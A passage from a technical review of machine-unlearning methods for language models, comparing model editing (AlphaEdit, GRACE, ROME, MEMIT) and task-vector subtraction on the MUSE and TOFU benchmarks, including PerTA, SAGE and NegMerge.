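AlphaEdit has no effect on the related key, but its edit is weaker and also affects the key (0, 1), which was not in the preserved set. If that key were in the preserved set too, no unused direction would remain and the edit would do nothing. In a real model, directions are almost never completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its measured strength (its eigenvalue) is no more than 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge that resembles the Wikipedia sample. They report that AlphaEdit improved on earlier methods by 36.7% on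 average.

Because of the projection, AlphaEdit cannot change an unwanted fact whose key lies entirely within the preserved directions. This may make facts about people who are prominent on Wikipedia harder to remove, because the sample could include them or very similar subjects.

### Storing edits beside the weights

GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*) attaches a list of edits to one layer. Each entry has a key (the hidden state that the previous layer produced for the edited prompt), a replacement output and a radius. For a new prompt, GRACE finds the key nearest to the prompt's hidden state. If the hidden state falls within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored one. Otherwise, the model uses the layer's own output.

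The radius determines which prompts an edit affects. GRACE enlarges it when a nearby prompt needs the same answer and shrinks it when a nearby prompt needs a different one. For unlearning, a radius that is too small would let a rephrased question reach the original layer, which still returns the fact. A radius that is too large would also block harmless questions.

WISE stores its edits in a side memory, a separate set of weights. For each prompt, it calculates an activation score to choose between the side memory and the original weights. *WISE* (2024) reports that almost all unrelated questions had low scores, while the edited prompts and their paraphrases went to the side memory. GRACE and WISE are editing methods, but not locate-and-edit methods as defined here. Anyone who has the model's files can detach GRACE's list or WISE's side memory and get the original model back, so neither method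 removes anything from the weights.

### What should the model output instead?

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer contains no information. An ordinary edit might teach the model that the Space Needle is in Paris. An unlearning edit teaches it to respond to the same prompt with, for example, "I don't know." The two edits use the same formulas and differ only in their target.

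*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) tried three other targets on TOFU. In one question, the model has to name a popular book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and the correct answer is "Artistic Authority: Leading with Creativity".

| Edit target | What the edit installs |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't know", or a refusal that names the author |
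| Dummy word | "dummy" |
| Wrong answer | "Culinary Delights: The Spice of Life" |
| Avoidant answer | a statement that the model has no information on the author's books, then a mention of *Pride and Prejudice* |

Refusals make sense to a user. Li and colleagues also argue that a model that has never seen some data should say it doesn't know, as chat models usually learn to do. But a retrained model may guess instead, in which case a refusal would differ from its behaviour and could show an outsider which facts had been removed. Li and colleagues found that stock refusals could lead to misleading answers and did not carry over well to rephrased questions, so they had the model write a separate refusal for each question, mentioning the question's subject.

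**A dummy word** is short and reveals nothing about the fact, though it looks like a malfunction to the user. Hossain and Kagal chose it because earlier work had found it more effective with ROME than "I don't know". They found that ROME worked better with this target than with longer ones, which left the edited model producing no output for some prompts. A long target probably makes it harder to find a single value that produces the right words.

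**Wrong answers** may look more like the guesses of a retrained model, but the edited model then states a falsehood, which could harm a real person more than the original fact did. The model can also add related falsehoods. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

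**Avoidant answers** stay on topic, so they may be more useful than a plain refusal. Hossain and Kagal used GPT-4 to write them. They are the longest of these targets, and they change the subject in a way that a retrained model probably would not.

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the end-of-text token, so the model should stop without answering. It also requires the new value to be perpendicular to the old one. In the two-number example, the new value (0, 1) already meets this condition because the old value is (2, 0). A new value of (1, 1) would not, because it would keep half of the old value's first number. ZeroUnlearn multiplies all of W by a matrix that removes the old value's direction. This affects the output for every key, so a related fact that uses the same direction also loses part of its value.

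Even after a target is chosen, removing every fact about a person remains a problem. ROME and MEMIT both compute the key from the subject's name alone, so all facts about that person share one key, and a matrix can return only one value for each key. If a developer uses ROME to remove a person's birthplace and then their employer, the search for the second value does not protect the first edit. If MEMIT receives both edits in one batch with different values, its least-squares fit produces a compromise between them. The penalty that keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" unchanged also works against complete removal, because it preserves the model's general representation of the person.

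Refusals partly avoid this problem because many questions can share one refusal. Li and colleagues join several questions into one prompt and make a single edit, which reduces the number of changes ROME or MEMIT has to make. They call this query merging.

### Does finding the fact help?

Locate-and-edit methods assume that a developer should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact, then used ROME to replace it at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new object's probability that it achieved.

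Causal tracing did not predict which layer would be best to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase on average.

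The comparison is less decisive than these percentages suggest, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for causal tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues still got similar results when they measured success on rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts, and when they repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, on another dataset and with another method of locating facts.

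They also tested an edit that lowers the probability of the correct object without installing a new one, which is closer to unlearning. Locating the fact mattered no more for this edit than for the others. Across all their types of edit and editing methods, including MEMIT and fine-tuning a few layers, causal tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer did.

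Causal tracing may still be useful for finding the right part of the model on average, even if it cannot pick a layer for each fact. Hase and colleagues accept that it revealed the importance of the last token of the subject's name, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues found that edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18, close to the middle layers that causal tracing had identified.

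Another reply draws on a conjecture by Meng and colleagues in the original ROME paper that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a developer could write a new fact into one layer whether or not the old fact was there, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' results. They offer a similar explanation, that information builds up over many layers and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, causal tracing shows where a fact travels through the model, which may differ from where a developer can change it. They did not test this explanation directly, and their experiments cover only short factual prompts on models of up to six billion parameters.

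Overriding is enough to correct an outdated fact, because the user sees only the new answer, but it is a weaker basis for deletion. If an edit at layer 6 overrides information that layers 16 to 20 still contain, the old fact may remain in the weights. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered some facts after this kind of edit.

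## Why does subtracting a task vector leave memorised books and news almost intact?

MUSE tests unlearning on copyrighted text, and task-vector negation barely changed either of its two models. In July 2024, Lee and colleagues tested negation with recipe A, which subtracts the difference in weights between the reinforced model and the target model. They also tested Who's Harry Potter, which uses the same reinforced model but subtracts probabilities instead of weights.

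| | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News (LLaMA-2 7B)** | | | | |
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |
| **Books (ICLM-7B)** | | | | |
| Target model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
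| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5% | 63.6 |

Subtraction closed 1.2 of the 37.6 points between the target and retrained models' verbatim memorisation scores on the news articles, and 0.1 of 85.5 points on the books. The small drop on the news may be noise, because the edited model's 95% confidence interval (52.6 to 62.0) includes the target's score. Knowledge of the news articles rose slightly instead of falling, though this change is also within the interval.

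The only sizeable change was a 7-point fall in knowledge of the books, and the interval for that score (45.0 to 59.7) just includes the target's 59.4. Privacy leakage stayed the same to the first decimal place on both corpora, so an outsider could detect the forget set as easily as before.

Lee and colleagues' released code has the model continue each passage for up to 128 tokens by default, always choosing the most probable next token. It then averages the continuations' overlap with the original text over all passages. An average of 99.7 means that the model reproduced nearly every passage from the novels almost completely. The news average of 57.2 is harder to interpret because it could come from many half-correct continuations or from a mix of perfect copies and failures. The code can also report the highest score for any passage, which may matter more to a publisher than the average.

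### An introduction that contradicts the scores

Task vectors removed almost none of the memorisation and kept almost all of the target model's utility. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write in the paper's introduction that task vectors and negative preference optimisation (NPO) are "especially effective" at removing both kinds of memorisation but sharply reduce utility. That description fits NPO, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable while limiting how far it drifts from the target model. NPO scored 0 for memorisation and 0 for utility on both corpora.

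Two other statements in the paper have the same problem. The results section says that every method reduced the model's utility by at least 24.2%, but the edited news model scored 1.5% above the retrained model, and the edited books model 13.1% below it. The introduction also says that task vectors struggle with large forget sets and repeated requests, but the plots for those tests cover only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

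An earlier run with a much stronger subtraction that damaged the model could explain all three statements, but this is only a guess. The scores are better evidence because they appear twice, in the main results and again with confidence intervals. A researcher who relied on the introduction would expect a strong baseline, whereas the scores suggest that it does almost nothing.

### The target model already knows the text

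As in the two-weight example, a target model that already predicts the forget set well leaves recipe A little to subtract. A simplified picture shows how little. Suppose the loss on the forget set is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at zero, so that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the bottom. The target model sits at some distance d from the bottom, and further fine-tuning takes it all the way there. The task vector then has length d. Subtracting it with negation coefficient λ puts the model at a distance of (1 + λ)d, so:

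loss after subtraction = (1 + λ)² × loss before subtraction

A coefficient of 1 quadruples the loss. If the target's average loss on a book is 0.01 per token, it typically gives the correct token a probability of 99%, and quadrupling the loss to 0.04 lowers this to 96%. The correct token is still by far the most probable, so the model reproduces the passage exactly as before and the verbatim score does not change. Lowering the typical probability to 50% would take a coefficient of about 7.

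The same picture shows why gradient ascent had such a different effect. From the same starting point, a small step of gradient ascent moves the model as far as a small step of fine-tuning, but in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning steps then shrink as the model nears the bottom of the bowl, while ascent steps grow as the sides get steeper. If each ascent step increases the distance from the bottom by 10%, 50 steps multiply it by 117, whereas subtracting the task vector at most doubles it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a single pass of gradient ascent reduced both kinds of memorisation, and utility, to 0.

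Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) propose a related hypothesis in *Revisiting the Past*, that a task vector from the target model mixes the forget set's signal with knowledge the model already has, making it a noisy and biased estimate of what the forget set contributed. If they are right, the vector has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length.

Both accounts are inferences, since Lee and colleagues' scores do not include the length of the vector or the loss on the forget set. They fit the books well, because a model that scores 99.8 has almost nothing left to learn from the novels, but they fit the news articles less well. The target model scored only 58.4 on the articles, so ten more passes over the forget set should have taught it a lot, and subtracting what it learned should have had a visible effect.

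### What Who's Harry Potter shows about the reinforced model

Who's Harry Potter reduced verbatim memorisation to 19.7 on the news and 18.0 on the books, close to the retrained models' 20.8 and 14.3. It used the same reinforced model as task-vector negation, which had barely reduced memorisation, so that model must contain usable information about what to suppress.

The method multiplies the difference between the two models' probabilities by α, which plays the same role as the negation coefficient. Lee and colleagues chose an α of 4 for the news and 256 for the books. As an invented example for the news, suppose the target model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.60 and the reinforced model gives it 0.70. Subtracting four times the difference leaves 0.20. For the books, suppose the probabilities are 0.990 and 0.993. Subtracting the difference once leaves 0.987, and the model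 continues to recite the novel. Subtracting it 256 times leaves 0.222, and the model may produce a different word.

The two multipliers support the last section's account for the books, where the reinforced model seems to differ only slightly from the target. They are evidence against it for the news, where a multiplier of 4 was enough. The comparison is indirect because Lee and colleagues chose the multipliers by their effect on utility rather than by how far apart the two models were.

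When a method subtracts probabilities, multiplying the subtracted amount by 256 makes the effect on each probability exactly 256 times larger, until that probability reaches zero. Multiplying a weight change by 256 may not scale its effect by the same factor, because the model's output is a complicated function of its weights. A weight change also affects the model's response to every prompt, whereas subtracting probabilities has little effect on prompts where the two models give similar probabilities.

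Who's Harry Potter succeeded on verbatim copying but failed in other ways. On the news, it cut utility from 55.2 to 28.3 and raised privacy leakage to 109.6%, which is severe over-forgetting (the results table labels it "under-unlearn", contradicting the paper's own definition). On the books, the model stopped reciting the novels but still answered questions about them almost as well as the target model, with a knowledge score of 55.7 against 59.4. The method also has to run two models to generate each token.

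### Was the learning rate too low?

Lee and colleagues trained the reinforced model for ten passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A rate that low might have moved the weights so little that the model stayed almost identical to the target.

Their other results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. They trained the target models at the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and five passes taught ICLM-7B to recite the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent at that rate ruined both models in one pass. This rate can therefore change these models greatly when the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

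The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter more. Lee and colleagues used AdamW for gradient ascent and NPO. AdamW rescales the gradient so that the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. If they also used it to train the reinforced model, the steps would not have shrunk much as the loss approached its minimum, but they would have pointed in inconsistent directions and partly cancelled out. The resulting task vector would not be especially short but would consist largely of noise, which would be consistent with Rezaei and colleagues' hypothesis.

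The learning rate could still have contributed. *NegMerge* argues that negation results are highly sensitive to the fine-tuning settings, and that some fine-tuned models do not give a usable vector. Lee and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, so they tested task vectors only at that rate.

### Which coefficient did the experiment use?

It is unclear how strongly the negation was applied. The formula in the main text has no coefficient, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 1, but an appendix listing the value chosen for each method gives 2⁹, or 512, for task vectors on both corpora. The released code doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because its instructions list options for the learning rate and the number of passes but not for a coefficient.

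The books result would be easy to reconcile with a coefficient of 1, for the reasons given above, but not with a coefficient of 512. In the bowl-shaped picture, a coefficient of 512 multiplies the loss by 513², or about 263,000. A loss of 0.01 would rise to over 2,600, whereas random guessing would give a loss of about 10. The bowl is a poor approximation over such a distance, but a change that large should still have ruined the model unless the vector was practically zero. The news result is even harder to reconcile with 512, because the reinforced model clearly did differ from the target there, and subtracting 512 times that difference should have changed the scores substantially.

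The shared coefficient of 512 could be the largest value tried. The selection rule used the retrained model's utility as a floor. On the news, the edited model's utility never fell below that floor (55.8 against 55.0), so following the rule would have meant raising the coefficient to the top of the range. On the books, the rule could not work as intended because the target model's utility started at 66.9, already below the retrained model's 74.5.

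The published result could reflect a subtraction that was far too weak, a very large multiple of a vector that contained almost nothing, or a mistake in how the coefficient was applied. Publishing the scores for a range of coefficients would help distinguish between these explanations.

### A stronger subtraction destroys the news model

The assumption of linearity becomes less reliable as the changes to the weights grow, which is a problem for using a stronger subtraction when a weak one does nothing. Cai and colleagues provide evidence of the effects of a larger change. They repeated the MUSE news test with recipe B, which takes the vector from the base model. Their target and retrained models scored almost the same as Lee and colleagues' did, so the two tests had much the same starting point. The table gives their scores on MUSE's scale of 0 to 100, except for extraction strength, which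 runs from 0 to 1.

| News articles | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Utility | Extraction strength on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 0.295 |
| Retrained model | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 0.024 |
| Task vector subtracted | 10.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.011 |
| Each weight's change scaled by its gradients | 17.6 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 0.028 |
| The same, with squared gradients | 19.1 | 38.5 | 46.4 | 0.025 |

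The plain task vector removed the articles and nearly everything else, reducing utility from 55.5 to 2.3. When Cai and colleagues asked the edited model for the half-life of a plutonium isotope, a fact it should have kept from the retain set, it produced a string of digits and stray phrases. The edited model's verbatim score of 10.9 is below the retrained model's and probably reflects chance overlap in common words.

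The last two rows show PerTA, Cai and colleagues' own method, which shrinks the change to each weight according to how much that weight matters for the retain set. PerTA brought verbatim memorisation to within 3 points of the retrained model's score and recovered most of the utility. It also changed how the model answered questions about the forget set. Asked for the name of a tour guide in Rome, the model invented one, roughly as a model that had never read the article might. Since PerTA only reduces the size of changes, the plain vector already contained enough to remove the text, but it removed other things too. PerTA's utility was still about 10 to 14 points below the retrained model's.

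The starting model may explain only part of the difference between the two recipes. Recipe A may forget too little because the target model has already learned the text, and recipe B may forget too much because the base model has not. The direction of the difference supports this, but the two experiments came from different groups, who may have used different training settings, and such settings can change the results greatly. On the same news test, NPO destroyed the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment, scoring 0 for both verbatim memorisation and utility, but forgot too little in Cai and colleagues' rerun, scoring 37.4 and 52.1. Running both recipes with the same settings, and a range of coefficients for each, would be a much better test.

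The damage under recipe B probably also comes from overlap between the forget and retain sets, which both teach the model the BBC's writing style. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* makes a similar argument about methods that train the model to forget. It divides the words in the forget set into unwanted and general ones, for example by masking each word and treating it as general if a small language model can guess it from the context. A task vector adds together the effects of both kinds of word.

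Choosing the words more carefully might help, but the same paper has evidence that this is not enough. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words on TOFU's 5% task still reduced the model's utility by 74%. It also made the model worse at predicting the general words, even though the method no longer targeted them. Subtracting a vector computed from carefully chosen words may well cause the same damage as this direct training.

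### Using a checkpoint from before the book

When a book was part of the pretraining data, Recipe B has no clean base model to work from. Rezaei and colleagues propose using a checkpoint, one of the copies of the model's weights that developers routinely save during training. The developer picks a checkpoint from before the model saw the book, fine-tunes it on the book, and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the finished model.

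If a retain set is available, the method also fine-tunes on a sample of it, no larger than the forget set, and adds back a multiple of the change that results. The aim is to restore knowledge that the subtraction removed by accident. The full formula is:

unlearned model = target − α × (forget vector) + β × (retain vector)

The developer has to choose two coefficients, α and β, so this method doubles the tuning problem seen in the MUSE experiment.

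Rezaei and colleagues tested this method on TOFU, on MUSE's books and on RESTOR, a benchmark that feeds a model false documents about well-known people and checks whether unlearning restores what it knew before. They report that the method made models forget more effectively than vectors taken from the target model did, and scored better than other methods on MUSE's privacy leakage measure for the books. Checkpoints close to the point where the unwanted text entered training worked best, but one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could still be effective.

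This is encouraging for recipe B, but the recipe may be hard to apply to copyrighted books. Unlike the benchmarks' forget sets, a popular novel is likely to occur many times in pretraining data, as copies, excerpts and quotations in reviews. If the developer shuffled the data, some of these may appear near the start of training, and any checkpoint from before then would be almost untrained. Rezaei and colleagues recommend that developers keep an index of when each piece of text appears in training, which would at least show whether a usable checkpoint exists. Outsiders can try the method only on models whose developers publish their checkpoints, such as OLMo and Pythia.

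### Repeated requests

Copyright owners would not all request removal at once. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask, 31 days apart, for their data to be removed under European rules that allow 30 days for each request. The developer can't process the two together, so it has to unlearn the first person's data and then apply the method again to the resulting model to unlearn the second person's.

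To imitate successive removal requests, they enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, split it into four parts and removed the parts one after another. Utility fell considerably with each request for the methods they plotted (gradient ascent, NPO and their variants). *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* also deals with copyrighted text that a developer must remove in successive steps.

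In such cases, Recipe B lets a developer compute a vector for each request independently and subtract the vectors in any order, but anything the forget sets have in common gets subtracted every time. Suppose one weight was 1.0 in the base model, and training on all the news articles raised it to 1.4 because the increase helps the model write like a journalist. Each of the four forget sets on its own would raise it by 0.3, since each teaches the same habit. Subtracting all four vectors lowers the weight to 0.2, far below its value of 1.0 before the model was trained on any news.

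A developer could avoid this by fine-tuning the base model on all the forget sets so far after each request, then subtracting the combined vector from the original target model. In the example, the combined vector might be 0.35, which would leave the weight at 1.05. But the developer would have to keep all the texts it had promised to delete, along with the original target model, which can still reproduce them.

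## Why does the same subtraction remove too much from models trained on short biographies?

On TOFU, subtracting a task vector removes what the model learned about the chosen authors, but also most of what it learned about the other invented authors. Cai and colleagues found this in January 2026 with the one- and three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, using recipe B with 20 passes over the forget set and a negation coefficient of 1.

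The table averages their results for the 1B model over TOFU's three tasks. Forget quality is shown as a base-10 logarithm, so 0 means a perfect match with the retrained model and a value below about −1.3 indicates a detectable difference.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Model utility | Forget quality (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 | −11.8 |
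| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 | −6.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 | −81.1 |
| NPO | 0.086 | 0.246 | 0.198 | −4.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.491 | −8.7 |
| NPO plus training on the retain set | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 | −3.5 |

Subtraction brought the forget-set score almost exactly to the retrained model's level, but the retain-set score fell to 0.207 when it should have stayed near 0.75. In *SAGE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured 0.055 for the same model before it had seen any TOFU questions, so only about a fifth of what fine-tuning had added about the remaining authors survived. The 3B model kept a little more, scoring 0.304 on the retain set against 0.887 for its retrained model.

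### The damage falls on the other authors

Cai and colleagues also measured the overlap between the edited models' answers and the correct ones for four groups of questions. The models still did well on real authors and general facts, which they had learned in pretraining, but badly on the fictitious authors they were supposed to keep. Model utility understates this loss because six of its nine components test knowledge from pretraining. The answers remained fluent, whereas on MUSE's news articles recipe B left a model that produced strings of digits.

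The damage grew with the size of the forget set. Extraction strength on the retain set was 0.358 after the 1% task, 0.148 after the 5% task and 0.114 after the 10% task. One likely reason is that larger forget sets produced longer vectors. At 32 questions per update, 20 passes take about 25 updates for the 40 questions of the smallest task and about 250 for the 400 questions of the largest. More updates probably move the weights further, and the coefficient that scales the vector stayed at 1. Forget quality also fell, from −0.4 on the 1% task, where the test detected no difference from the retrained model, to −12.5 on the 10% task.

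Gradient ascent and NPO have average retain-set scores similar to subtraction's, but their results varied more with the size of the task. On the 1% task, both kept about 0.65 on the retain set and left the forget set at 0.18 to 0.19, nearly three times the retrained model's score. On the 5% and 10% tasks, both reduced the model's utility to 0.000. Subtraction's utility fell more gradually, from 0.556 on the 1% task to 0.478 on the 5% task and 0.451 on the 10% task. Like plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, subtraction uses no retain set, and of the methods that don't use one, it did the least damage on the two larger tasks.

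### One coefficient for a billion weights

Cai and colleagues attribute the harmful direction of the subtraction, seen earlier in its 30 largest changes, to the connection between the forgotten authors and other knowledge. On TOFU, fine-tuning the base model on ten invented authors teaches it their biographies, but probably also how to answer a question about a novelist's parents in TOFU's style. The model learns the same skill from the other 190 authors, and subtraction removes it for all of them.

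Under the linear approximation, halving the negation coefficient halves both the forgetting and the damage. Cai and colleagues found that the relation between the task vector and the retain set's gradient varies from weight to weight, so they give each weight its own coefficient.

Their method, PerTA (per-parameter task arithmetic), computes the gradients of the forget set's loss and the retain set's loss once, on the base model, and compares their sizes:

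w = (|g_f| + ε) / (|g_f| + |g_r| + 2ε)

new weight = target weight − w × (forget-only weight − base weight)

g_f and g_r are the forget and retain gradients for a single weight, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight matters much more for the forget set than for the retain set, w is close to 1 and the weight gets almost the full subtraction, while in the opposite case w is close to 0 and the weight hardly changes. A second version squares the gradients, which pushes w closer to 0 or 1. The squares approximate the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

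In a hypothetical example, two weights both have a task-vector entry of 0.1. The forget set's gradients are −8 for the first weight and −2 for the second, and the retain set's are −2 and −8, so the first weight matters mostly for forgetting and the second mostly for retention.

| What the developer subtracts | Coefficients | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
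| Half the vector | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PerTA with gradients | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| PerTA with squared gradients | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The formula ignores the signs of the gradients, although the diagnosis was about direction. If subtracting a weight's entry would lower the loss on the retain set, PerTA shrinks that helpful change as much as a harmful one of the same size. Cai and colleagues reason that a weight's importance does not depend on the gradient's direction, which is true, but the sign also determines whether a particular change does harm.

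### What PerTA gains, and what half a vector gains

Cai and colleagues also tried a constant coefficient of 0.5 and other powers of the gradients. The next table gives all of these results for the 1B model, averaged over the three tasks.

| Version of the vector | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Model utility | Forget quality (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 | −6.2 |
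| Half the vector | 0.096 | 0.439 | 0.565 | −1.8 |
| PerTA with gradients | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 | −0.7 |
| PerTA with squared gradients | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 | −0.9 |
| PerTA with fourth powers | 0.091 | 0.475 | 0.571 | −1.8 |
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0 |

The two main versions of PerTA roughly double the retain set's score and bring forget quality close to the retrained model's, but they still lose about half of the text that should be retained.

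Halving the whole vector, which takes no gradients and no retain set, recovers slightly more retained text than either of them. It achieves about 94% of the whole vector's reduction in extraction strength on the forget set and does 56% of the damage on the retain set. This tradeoff is better than the linear approximation predicts, probably because extraction strength stops falling once the correct words are no longer the most probable. The second half of the vector therefore adds a lot of damage and little forgetting. Much of PerTA's advantage over the plain task vector thus comes from comparing it with a vector that was too long.

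Scaling weights individually does help somewhat. The version with fourth powers matches subtracting half the vector on forget quality, forgets slightly more and keeps more of the retain set (0.475 against 0.439). The comparison is slightly uneven because Cai and colleagues tried several powers. Still, they found that the best constant varies and results are highly sensitive to it, whereas the two main versions of PerTA have no coefficient to tune.

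Unlike plain subtraction, PerTA also needs a retain set. A fifth of the examples gave results close to those from the full set, but the developer must still have those texts.

The balance between forgetting and retaining changes with the model. On the 5% task, PerTA with an eight-billion-parameter Llama kept 0.882 on the retain set, close to the retrained model's 0.992, but left 0.164 on the forget set, over twice the retrained model's 0.074. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5, it kept only 0.412 of 0.855 on the retain set. Forget quality was −4.5 for Llama and −3.5 for Phi-3.5, so both were easy to distinguish from the retrained models. Cai and colleagues give no results for the plain vector on these two models, so it is unclear how much PerTA improved on it.

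### Running time and rounding

The subtraction takes about a hundredth of a second on the 1B model. Nearly all the time goes into fine-tuning the forget-only model, and PerTA adds about two minutes to compute the gradients.

| Minutes, Llama 3.2 1B | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task vector | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| PerTA with gradients | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Gradient difference | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
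| NPO plus training on the retain set | 4.7 | 12.4 | 23.0 |

PerTA's time saving over NPO grows with the size of the task, as Cai and colleagues emphasise, but its saving over gradient difference shrinks from 30% on the smallest task to 6% on the largest. Estimating the gradients from a fifth of the data cuts PerTA's time by about a minute and a half.

They also checked whether rounding the weights restores the forgotten information about the authors. Developers round, or quantise, weights to save memory. If subtraction moved a weight by less than the rounding step, the edited and original weights may round to the same number, which would undo the edit. After rounding, PerTA's extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.072 to 0.095, and forget quality fell from −0.7 to −1.3. The retain set's score also rose, from 0.376 to 0.421, as it would if the model had moved part of the way back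 towards the target.

This is a small relapse. Cai and colleagues conclude that PerTA still outperforms the other methods after the attack, but the scores they list for those methods are the same as before rounding. They did not include the plain task vector, so it is unknown how well its changes would survive rounding, though they are larger than PerTA's and so less likely to disappear.

### Stronger competitors on the same models

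The training-based methods in Cai and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones score much higher on the retain set. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran several newer methods on the same Llama models and tasks, including weighted gradient ascent, which changes how much each token counts in the loss. On the 1B model, it averaged 0.069 on the forget set and 0.622 on the retain set. PerTA with gradients had almost the same forget score, 0.072, but scored only 0.376 on the retain set.

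Zhang and colleagues did not measure forget quality, so the newer methods may resemble the retrained model less than one would infer from their extraction scores. On the two larger tasks, weighted gradient ascent lowered the forget score to about 0.033, well below the retrained model's 0.06, a sign of over-forgetting. The absolute value of its privacy leakage was between 54% and 87%, compared with MUSE's limit of 5%.

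SAGE itself repairs a finished weight change, whatever method produced it. It runs 128 examples from the retain set through the model, records the inputs to each layer and finds the directions in which those inputs are strongest. It then shrinks the change along each of these directions by a factor of:

1 / (1 + λσ²)

Here σ measures how strongly the retain set uses the direction, and λ is the strength of the repair, not the negation coefficient. If λσ² is 9, a tenth of the change in that direction remains, and if σ is 0, all of it remains. SAGE then scales up the result to restore any forgetting lost in the repair.

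Across three sizes of Llama, SAGE raised the average retain score of six training-based methods from 0.587 to 0.741 while leaving their forget scores almost unchanged. A task vector is also a change to the weights, so SAGE should apply to it, but the methods that Zhang and colleagues improved with SAGE were all training-based.

### Keeping only the entries that agree

*NegMerge* deals with over-forgetting without a retain set by subtracting only the task-vector entries whose sign agrees across several fine-tuned models. In tests on CLIP, changing the fine-tuning settings shifted accuracy on the forget set by up to 15 percentage points. Merging 30 models set more than 90% of the vector's entries to zero, so subtraction changed only 5% to 10% of the weights.

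On the same eight image tasks as the original task-vector experiments, this lowered the smallest CLIP model's average accuracy to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 60% in both cases. An image classifier made to forget a random tenth of its training pictures also ended up closer to a retrained model. Its average difference from that model in accuracy and exposure to a membership attack was 1.07 points, compared with 1.62 for a single vector.

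In one check, subtracting only the entries whose signs disagreed lowered accuracy on a set of car photographs from 59.6% to 40.2%, while subtracting only the entries that agreed lowered it to 27.4%. The disagreeing entries, which the method discards, therefore also had a considerable but weaker effect on the forget set.

All of these experiments used image models. An appendix predicts that the method will extend to language models because many of them are also transformers, but it doesn't test this. On TOFU, the filter would probably keep the entries for the biographies' shared style, as it would for the BBC's style.

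Training time could also be a problem. At 4.8 minutes per forget-only model on the 10% task, the 10 to 30 models that NegMerge uses would take between 48 minutes and almost two and a half hours. The NegMerge researchers don't count this as extra training because a developer would train that many models anyway to find good settings, but Cai and colleagues trained only one.

### The length of the vector and where it starts

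Recipe A left MUSE's books and news almost intact, while recipe B destroyed the news model. The two experiments differed in the model from which fine-tuning started, which determines what the vector contains, and in the vector's length, which determines how far the subtraction goes. Cai and colleagues trained their forget-only model for MUSE at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate they used for TOFU and ten times the rate Lee and colleagues used for the reinforced model. Some of the damage to the news model may therefore come from a long vector rather than the choice of base model.

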